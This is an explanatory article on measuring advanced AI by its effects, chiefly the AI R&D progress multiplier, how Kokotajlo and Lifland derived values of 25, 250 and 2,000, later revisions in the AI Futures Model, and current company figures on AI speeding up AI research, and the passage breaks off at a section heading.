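# Measuring advanced AI by its effects: research-speed multipliers, discovery rates and economic growth

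## Why some measures of advanced AI drop the comparison with humans

An outcome measure of artificial intelligence (AI) rates a system by the effects of its use, such as how many times faster research goes, how quickly scientific discoveries arrive, or how fast the economy grows. Most familiar definitions of advanced AI are instead human-parity milestones, which a system meets once it does as well as some chosen group of people. These milestones do not help with systems that already outperform every human, and they can miss a system that changes the world a great deal but lacks many human abilities.

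### Milestones set by human performance

The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many competing definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets a higher threshold, requiring performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "High-level machine intelligence", a related term, refers to a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. These thresholds differ a good deal, but all are set relative to the range of human ability.

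Some researchers have replaced the single threshold with a graded scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tasks cover ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and the system's score on each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. A system can beat nearly everyone at one faculty and fall below the median at another. *A Definition of AGI* also divides cognition into ten domains, but it gives one overall percentage. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on that scale and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

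Percentages like these stop at 100, so they cannot rank systems that outperform every human, even if one is many times better than another. The top level of the Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, is a system that "outperforms 100% of humans", according to the table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Among narrow systems, the table puts the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish in the same cell as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and offers no way to rank one chess program above the other. The position of the ceiling is also uncertain, because adding or removing one exceptional person from the human sample would move it. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but observed that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

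Comparisons with humans can be extended beyond the level of the best individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This raises the threshold, but a system could still pass it. Another method takes the gap between the median professional and the best one as a unit, and counts how many units a system is above the best. This scale has no upper limit in theory, but using it would require measuring ability at levels no human has reached.

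Other critics object to using humans as the yardstick at any level of performance. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are neither fully general nor an end point among possible minds, and that people could not meaningfully take part in some domains at all. In those domains, the share of humans that a system beats provides little information. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures, and finds no reason to treat it as the natural reference point. It prefers to measure how quickly a system acquires new skills, which is still a property of the system. Outcome measures go further by measuring the system's effects instead.

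### Research speed, discovery and growth

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves when AI helps the researchers than when it doesn't. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates a multiplier of 25 for a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies. A company with such a system would make as much progress in one week as it would in 25 weeks without AI help. The estimate rises to 250 for a system vastly better than the best human researcher, and to 2,000 for one vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. The multiplier distinguishes these three systems, whereas all of them would score 100% at AI research on a percentage-of-humans scale. The figures are forecasts, and *Takeoff Forecast* acknowledges that they rest substantially on intuitive judgment.

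Rates of discovery extend the idea to science and technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925–2025 into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. They expect some fields to speed up more than others, because mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, while particle physics and drug development have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. "A century in a decade" is therefore a kind of average across fields, and the figure depends on how one weights them.

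Economic growth is the broadest of the measures. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, thinks of transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable. An economy growing at 3% a year would then grow at 30%, and double in under three years instead of about twenty-three. Kokotajlo quotes her in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, but objects that growth is an effect of AI capabilities and may trail them by years.

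### From Good's argument to multipliers

The reasoning behind these measures goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good began by comparing an ultraintelligent machine with people, writing that it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People matter only to the first step of this argument, because each later machine is compared with the machine that designed it.

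Good's conclusion needs an assumption about the size of each improvement, because each could be smaller than the last, and shrinking improvements can die away. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. The argument turned to growth rates in 1985, when, according to Genewein and colleagues, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff became the first to discuss whether self-improvement could bring hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows.

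Holden Karnofsky was setting priorities for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and wanted to know which developments might affect the most people most deeply. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not require the system to be conscious or to do everything that people can. One of his examples is a system that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did.

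Karnofsky's more detailed version restores some of the comparison with humans. A system qualifies if it can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it can do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Only the third route, through surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI, is not defined by comparison with human work. Like "AGI", "transformative" is a yes-or-no label. The term had begun to gain a following among scholars by the time of *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Cotra's version attached a number to it.

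The research multipliers date from the 2020s. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with forecasting specialists to define a "3X acceleration" of AI progress in terms of the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their figures in the same year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines Good's "intelligence explosion" in similar terms, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

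### Rates, baselines and production functions

Reading such statements correctly takes a few ideas from economics, all of which have everyday counterparts.

Human-parity milestones describe a level of ability, or how much there is at a given moment. The outcome measures describe rates, or how fast something changes, or compare one rate with another. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed history, the world of 1926 has lived through one year at ten times the normal pace. It stands roughly where the real world stood in 1935, which does not make it ten times as advanced as the real 1926. A high rate also doesn't have to be rising. Cotra's "tenfold acceleration" is a jump from one growth rate to a higher one, whereas Good's argument concerns progress that might keep getting faster.

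Every multiplier also needs a baseline. Suppose a bakery makes 100 loaves a day. Over a year the owner hires more bakers and buys a mixing machine, and production rises to 300. With the new bakers alone, the bakery would have made perhaps 200, so the machine's multiplier is 300 divided by 200, or 1.5, rather than 3. Nobody baked those 200 loaves, so the owner has to estimate the number. A no-AI baseline is likewise an estimate of the progress the same laboratory would have made over the same period without AI help. Last year's progress is a poor substitute, because the laboratory may have added staff and computing power in the meantime.

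A gain in one input seldom produces an equal gain in output. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that if AI made the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster, research as a whole would speed up far less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and then discuss the results. In a hypothetical project where coding takes half the time and waiting takes the other half, coding 100 times faster would make the project 1.98 times as fast, and no coding speed could make it more than twice as fast.

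A production function is a rule that turns inputs into an output. For the bakery, let $L$ be the number of bakers, $K$ the number of ovens and $Y$ the amount of bread, with one baker and one oven producing one unit:

$$Y = L^{0.6} K^{0.4}$$

Doubling the number of bakers without adding ovens multiplies the bread by $2^{0.6}$, about 1.52, because the new bakers spend part of the day queuing. The bread doubles only if the owner doubles the ovens too. The exponent 0.6 is the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers, which means that one per cent more bakers gives about 0.6 per cent more bread if the number of ovens stays the same. The rule could also be harsher, with every baker needing their own oven and producing nothing without one.

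| Bakers | Ovens | Bread, if bakers can partly replace ovens | Bread, if every baker needs an oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 15.8 | 1 |

The two rules differ in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the gentler rule and 0 in the harsher one. Whenever it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however much of the other there is. The gentler rule also has an absurd implication, that a single oven could feed a city if there were enough bakers. A production function that fits a bakery of ordinary size may fail badly far outside that range. Chan and colleagues give a similar warning about models of research, which economists have checked against growth of a few per cent a year but not against anything like explosive growth.

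Their own model of AI research is a production function whose output is a rate:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it improves. $E$ is the amount of research labour, by people or AI systems, and $\lambda$ is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to that labour. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in quality takes more labour than the last. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also adds research labour, so $E$ grows with $A$ and the equation includes Good's loop. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which corresponds to the ovens in the bakery example.

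Two questions about the outcome measures remain open. The first is whether their values can rise indefinitely. Unlike a percentage, a multiplier has no maximum, but experiments, computing power or the laws of physics may still limit how much research can speed up. The second is what the measures capture. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25-fold figure belongs to a system that, by definition, runs as thirty times as many agents as the company has human researchers, each working thirty times as fast as the best of them. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the intelligence of each agent and how much from the number of agents and their computing power, since adding agents can speed up research without making any of them more intelligent.

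## The AI R&D progress multiplier and how its values were derived

The figures of 25, 250 and 2,000 come from a forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research. They forecast how long the company would take to get from AI that codes better than any person to AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. They estimated how many years human researchers would need for each step, then used the multiplier to account for how much AI would shorten that time.

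### What the multiplier counts

The AI R&D progress multiplier compares two hypothetical versions of the leading AI project. In the first, researchers use AI to speed up algorithmic progress, which means getting more capable AI from the same amount of computing power. In the second, they may not use any AI from after 2024 for that purpose. The multiplier is the number of weeks, $N$, that the second version needs to make as much algorithmic progress as the first makes in one week.

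Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that in each run, the project's total computing power and the size of its largest training run may grow by at most about 1%. The researchers may use the extra computing power only to try out better algorithms. A company that trained a stronger model by buying more chips would therefore not raise its multiplier.

The no-AI baseline permits AI in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role", because AI research would be impossible without any AI to study. Researchers may experiment on models, generate training data with them, or distil a large model into a smaller one, but they may not use AI to choose experiments, to write and run the code for those experiments, or to improve the training process.

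The baseline also needs a workforce. If it used each company's current staff and computing power, a company with very capable AI could dismiss most of its researchers and its multiplier would rise sharply, even though the AI hadn't changed. A large delivery of chips would also raise the multiplier, because advanced AI is better than people at using a lot of computing power. To avoid this, Kokotajlo and Lifland give every company the same baseline, which is the staff and computing power that OpenBrain would have if growth trends continued and nobody automated research. They admit that the rules are inelegant and call this one the least bad solution they found. Because the baseline workforce is a projection, nobody can calculate a multiplier from a company's own records alone.

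The multiplier differs from a speedup in coding, because coding is only one part of research. It also differs from productivity uplift, which is how much more work a person gets done with AI. A researcher who prepares twice as many experiments a week has an uplift of 2, but the field doesn't advance twice as fast if those experiments have to queue for the same chips.

Overall AI progress is broader than either, because it includes the growth of training compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to that growth. If software improved 25 times as fast while training compute grew at its usual pace, overall progress would run at $0.5 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 1 = 13$ times its normal speed. They therefore put the overall speed-up at about half the software speed-up when the multiplier is high. The two are closer at low values. For example, a multiplier of 2 would give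 an overall speed-up of 1.5.

The multiplier also describes a single moment. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave the example of an AI with a million-fold multiplier in a laboratory that has almost reached the limits of algorithmic efficiency. The AI would make very little progress there because hardly any improvements would be left to find, although it would progress very quickly in a laboratory today. A multiplier of 10 in some future year therefore means progress ten times as fast as people would make on that year's problems, rather than ten times the rate of progress in 2025.

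### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland attach a multiplier to each of four imagined systems.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Multiplier | Median years for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 |
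| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

By the full definition, a company with a superhuman coder can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Coding here means implementing experiments, not thinking of them or choosing which to run. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research.

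Kokotajlo and Lifland define the two higher milestones by the spread of human ability. A superintelligent AI researcher must exceed the company's best researcher by the ratio between the best and the median researcher there, applied twice. If the best researcher were three times as good as the median one, the system would have to be nine times as good as the best. Artificial superintelligence must have the same kind of lead at every cognitive task, measured against whole professions instead of one company's staff.

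Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore had to define all four systems by starting from the best humans. The lower two milestones require human parity plus a certain speed and number, and the upper two are defined as multiples of a gap between humans.

### A superhuman coder: 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a speed-up of about 100 times for coding as a whole, because the agents are numerous and fast, and all of them code as well as the best person. To estimate how much this speeds up research, where experiments still take time to run, they list ways a laboratory could use almost unlimited coding labour and guess a range for each.

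| Effect on research speed | Guessed range | Midpoint of the range (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving computing power to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Blind spots shared by identical agents | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |

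The top row depends on how laboratories divide their chips. They now split them among many teams because a single team couldn't keep them all busy. If a team with 20% of the chips got all of them, it would work perhaps 1.5 times as fast, since the chips would sit idle while its members wrote the next experiment. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, so the same team could work nearly five times as fast. The laboratory could then concentrate its chips on whatever matters most.

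Multiplying the ranges together gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. The calculation omits the little help the coder would give in choosing experiments, which is a reason to raise the figure, but a similar calculation for the next milestone gave an implausibly high result, which is a reason to lower it. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5, which they called a guess.

The coding speed-up of 100 is not a factor in this product. It is used only to show that coding time becomes negligible, and a speed-up of 50 or 500 would have led to much the same list. Each of the four gains comes from getting more out of the chips the laboratory already has. The estimate of 5 is in effect an estimate of how much experiment compute laboratories fail to use well today because coding labour is scarce.

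### A superhuman AI researcher: 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland made three estimates for the next milestone. For the first, they extended the same list with further gains from prioritising, debugging and shrinking experiments. They also added two gains in research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Having many more agents think about each choice would improve taste by a factor of 2 to 8, and having better agents would improve it by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Combined with the superhuman coder's own speed-up, these gains gave a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They set this estimate aside because it felt too high.

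That decision casts some doubt on the figure of 5, which came from the same procedure. People seem to guess high when they break a speed-up into parts. In a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for another estimate, five researchers put the total speed-up in a similar scenario at about 5, while their guesses for the separate parts multiplied to 14. If 5.8 is too high in the same proportion, the superhuman coder's multiplier falls to about 2. But nobody knows whether the researchers' direct answers were more accurate than the products.

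The estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland explain most fully starts from a simpler, hypothetical situation and adds complications one at a time. In that situation, a digital copy replaces each person at OpenBrain and works thirty times as fast. Each copy does thirty weeks of work in one calendar week, but the company's chips run no faster, so each week of work has only a thirtieth of the usual computing power. The speed-up depends on how much this shortage of computing power slows research.

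In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on chips. They then extended the estimate from a tenfold cut in computing power to a thirtyfold cut, which gave 22% of normal speed, and multiplied that by thirty to get about 7.

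The formula they give for this step comes out slightly higher:

$$30 \times 0.4^{\log 30 / \log 10} \approx 30 \times 0.26 \approx 7.7$$

This calculation follows the gentler bakery rule, with almost the same exponents. Thirty times the labour with the same number of ovens gives $30^{0.6}$, or 7.7, times the bread. The small arithmetic slip matters much less than the decision to lower the poll's median reply from 0.6 to 0.4. Using the original median would have given 14. Replies from researchers who run experiments ranged from 0.2 to about 0.9, which would give multipliers from 3 to 26. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 because AI works around the clock, but Kokotajlo preferred not to extrapolate that far from the poll.

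The company would also have thirty times as many workers. Most of them would be waiting for the same chips, but they could watch experiments and stop the unpromising ones early, think harder about each design, or work on theory that needs little computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed what the extra workers could do and estimated the gain from them at a factor of 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.

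The next step accounts for quality, since every agent is as good as the best researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. Eight people replied, and their median answer was 6.25, while the forecasters had expected 4. A real company has a mixture of people, so they credited the superhuman AI researcher with half of this gain in the multiplicative sense, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

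The last adjustment is a penalty. A staff made up of copies of one excellent researcher would share that researcher's blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies research speed by something between about a quarter and 0.95, which has a midpoint of roughly 0.5. The whole estimate is then

$$7 \times 3 \times 2.5 \times 0.5 \approx 26$$

with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. Speed and numbers contribute a factor of 21. Better researchers contribute 2.5, but the penalty for making them all alike takes back most of that, and leaves a factor of about 1.25. On this reckoning, a superhuman AI researcher speeds up research mainly because it is fast and cheap to copy, and only slightly because it thinks better than the people it replaces.

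The remaining estimate comes from a more direct question. In a March 2024 survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how fast overall AI progress would be if each of their colleagues had thirty AI copies, all working thirty times as fast, while computing power kept growing as usual. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied it by the same 2.5 for better researchers. The result was 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

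They were surprised that two methods agreed so closely, and chose 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the factor of 2.5, so an error in the survey of eight friends would shift both in the same direction. The direct estimate also omits the penalty for identical copies, even though the people surveyed were imagining copies of a whole, varied staff. Including the penalty would lower that estimate from 24 to about 12.

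### A superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence: 250 and 2,000

The survey of eight friends supplies the next step as well. Their median answer fell from 6.25 to 3.25 when they considered research taste alone and ignored engineering skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the lower figure because they expect engineering to stop being the constraint once AI does it so well. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human:

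$$25 \times 3.25^2 \approx 25 \times 10 = 250$$

The choice between the two survey answers matters a lot, since using 6.25 would have given a factor of 39 (6.25 squared) and a multiplier of nearly 1,000. The speed and number of the agents don't change at this stage, so the whole tenfold increase comes from better judgment about experiments, and the multiplier depends more clearly on how well the AI thinks than at any other stage of the ladder. The increase is also an extrapolation, because it assumes that each further step above the best human is worth as much as the step from the median researcher to the best.

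They estimate that artificial superintelligence is about 1.25 steps further on, each the size of the previous step. A little under one step accounts for comparing the system with a whole profession instead of one company, and about half a step extends its ability from AI research to every other cognitive task. The previous step multiplied progress by 10, so 1.25 steps would multiply it by $10^{1.25}$, or about 18. They reduce this to 8 because they expect diminishing returns to further research, though the 8 is not based on any survey or measurement. Multiplying 250 by 8 gives a progress multiplier of 2,000. They accept that the multiplier must eventually level off, but their best guess is that it would pass 1,000 first.

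### What the surveys can support

Four small surveys lie behind these numbers.

| Respondents | Number | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users who do machine-learning research | 185 | How much faster would your research go with ten times the computing power? | 1.2 to 2 times, towards the upper end |
| AI safety researchers on Slack | 6 | The same question, and how fast with a tenth of the computing power? | 1.18 times; 0.6 times |
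| Friends of the forecasters, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 8 | How much faster with all the best staff than with all median staff? | 6.25 times; 3.25 for research taste alone |
| Current or former staff of leading AI companies | 5 | How fast would AI progress be with thirty copies of everyone at thirty times the speed? | About 5 times |

Only the Twitter poll had a sizeable number of respondents, but they were asked about having more computing power, whereas the derivation required estimates of the effect of having less. The poll therefore provided little more than a general sense of how much chips matter. Respondents also disagreed widely. About a quarter expected to go less than 20% faster, while more than a third expected to go over twice as fast.

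If the five company employees were a random sample, there would be a 94% chance that the median view among all such employees lay between their lowest and highest answers, 1.5 and 20. The two conversions described above turn that range into a multiplier between 7.5 and 100. But nobody chose the respondents at random. One group consisted of friends of the forecasters, and all the respondents were judging situations they had never experienced. Their answers can support the claim that such a system would speed up research several times over, and perhaps a hundredfold, but can't distinguish a multiplier of 25 from one of 12 or 50. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their surveys of computing power informal and "better than nothing", which seems fair.

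### From multipliers to dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the multipliers to convert the years people would need working alone into calendar time. For example, their median estimate is that people working alone would need 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one. They assume that the field will have accumulated ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, when AI matches the median researcher, and that people would need five more years to build AI that matches the best one. The total therefore grows by half, from 10 to 15 years. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice more, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If the assumed five years were ten, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19.

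AI speeds up the work throughout the step, and its help improves along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from its value at one milestone, $m_1$, to its value at the next, $m_2$. If people alone would take $H$ years, and the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work, the calendar time is

$$t = H \times \frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

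With 19 years and multipliers of 25 and 250, $t$ is 0.3 years, or a little under four months. With 95 years and multipliers of 250 and 2,000, it is 0.16 years, or about two months. Both results match the medians from their simulation. The forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its median date for superintelligence was April 2028. The 80% interval was wide, from June 2027 to beyond 2100, mostly because the human years were uncertain. The simulation treated the multipliers as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation.

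### The model of December 2025

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which renames the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and redefines the milestones. The main coding milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff and be as productive as they were without AI. It no longer has to be thirty times as fast or run in thirty times as many copies. The superhuman AI researcher keeps its name but also loses those requirements, and now only has to automate coding and match the best human's research taste. The values of 5 and 25 therefore do not carry over to the new milestones.

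The new model also corrects mistakes in the companion forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast assumed that a constant multiplier of 2 would keep software efficiency growing twice as fast, which ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It also overestimated the multipliers of AI systems between the present and the superhuman coder, partly because of a programming error and an optimistic method of filling in the values. The AI Futures Project found that correcting these two problems delayed the predicted arrival by about two years. Counting experiment compute as an input to research, which the old model had left out, added about one more year. These changes, along with others to the estimates, moved the date given by the median settings from January 2027 to December 2031.

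Kokotajlo and Lifland had assigned a multiplier to each milestone by hand, whereas the new model calculates it. The model multiplies the number of experiments a project can run by its research taste to get research effort, so taste five times better makes each experiment worth five times as much. Faster coding lets the project run more experiments, but only until its chips are fully occupied. Lifland told AXRP that, as far as he remembered, unlimited coding labour would give an uplift of about 15 in the model. Further acceleration has to come mainly from better taste or more chips.

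Whether progress keeps accelerating through taste alone depends on two quantities. To make software ten times as efficient, a project has to multiply its accumulated research by $10^{\beta}$. Software that is ten times as efficient improves taste, and so multiplies research effort by $10^{m}$. The ratio between the time that one doubling of uplift takes and the time that the previous doubling took is

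$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, then $b$ is below 1 and the doublings come faster and faster. The *AI 2027* forecast implied a $b$ of about 0.7. With the new median values of 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, $b$ is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The uncertainty is wide, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. The model also includes growth in computing power, which the old forecast did not, so capabilities can still rise quickly when taste alone would not be enough.

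The forecasters still calculate $m$ by combining the ratio between the best and the median researcher's taste with an estimate of how quickly AI moves through the human range. The eight friends had estimated this ratio at 3.25. By August 2026 Lifland had raised his own estimate from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from a test of research taste by P-Zero Research.

### Tracking "uplift minus one"

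The December model used time horizons to estimate how far away the Automated Coder was. Time horizons express the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that the result was far too sensitive to one setting, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Changing that setting could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggested that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) still treated the time-horizon trend as the best single piece of evidence. They moved their median dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

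In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift as an alternative and gave it the most weight. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and track how fast the remainder doubles. If the uplift is now $U_0$, the target is $U_1$ and the remainder doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

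$$T \times \log_2 \frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, uplift would reach the target in spring 2028. The group's full model uses a target of 32, which would add only about four months. Present uplift matters much more. Starting from 1.04, the lower end of METR's measurements and roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers possible, reaching 20 would take almost four years.

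The doubling time comes largely from surveys of staff at Anthropic, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The forecasters expect staff to exaggerate, but argue that this would not distort the trend much unless the exaggeration had been growing. A more serious weakness is that the trend has only two points, which were measured differently. The earlier is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later is a geometric mean from a different survey.

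Even a reliable trend in coding uplift would not be a trend in the progress multiplier. The Automated Coder's 20 or 32 is a coding uplift, comparable to the hundredfold coding speed-up in the 2025 forecast, which translated into a progress multiplier of only 5. A reader of the August update also objected that AI could make engineers enormously faster while still depending on them for some essential task, so a company could not do without them at any level of uplift. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so the force of the objection depends on whether that assumption is true.

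The same update lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project also reviewed *AI 2027*, which had depicted a multiplier of 1.5 by early 2026. It judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace and lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up software research when the scenario began.

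## How much AI speeds up AI research now

The multipliers of 5, 25 and 250 are for AI systems that don't exist yet. The AI that companies already use also has a multiplier, but nobody can observe it because there is no identical company without AI for comparison. Companies instead publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much code AI writes, and infer speed from them. Most of the figures below come from the companies themselves.

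### Doubled progress as a safety threshold

Anthropic's safety policy depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy treats AI research as automated if a model meets either of two conditions. The first, a human-parity milestone, is that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second, an outcome measure, is that the automation of research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, which Anthropic paraphrases as two years of progress in one.

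Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, not by hiring people or buying chips, because the company wants to detect early when AI development is accelerating itself. The threshold therefore needs a baseline without AI, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier does. Anthropic expects that doubling the pace would take far more than doubling headcount or hourly output.

In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition, though it held this view with "less confidence than for any prior model".

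### Code, agents and experiments

The simplest measures are counts of activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and counts automatically generated files as not written by Claude.

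But the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. An engineer who spent as long instructing Claude and checking its work as she used to spend typing would be no faster, even if Claude wrote every line. Anthropic already has a similar problem, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

Code per engineer is closer to a measure of speed. Lines merged per engineer per day at Anthropic hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Claude may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and engineers may ask for things they would never have written by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of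 errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened without Claude, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day of agent work counts the same whether or not it leads to an improvement.

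OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. Experiments are a direct input to progress, but OpenAI's computing power grew considerably over the same period, so agents don't account for the whole increase. OpenAI doesn't convert any of these figures into a multiplier, and it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the figures do.

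### Asking the staff

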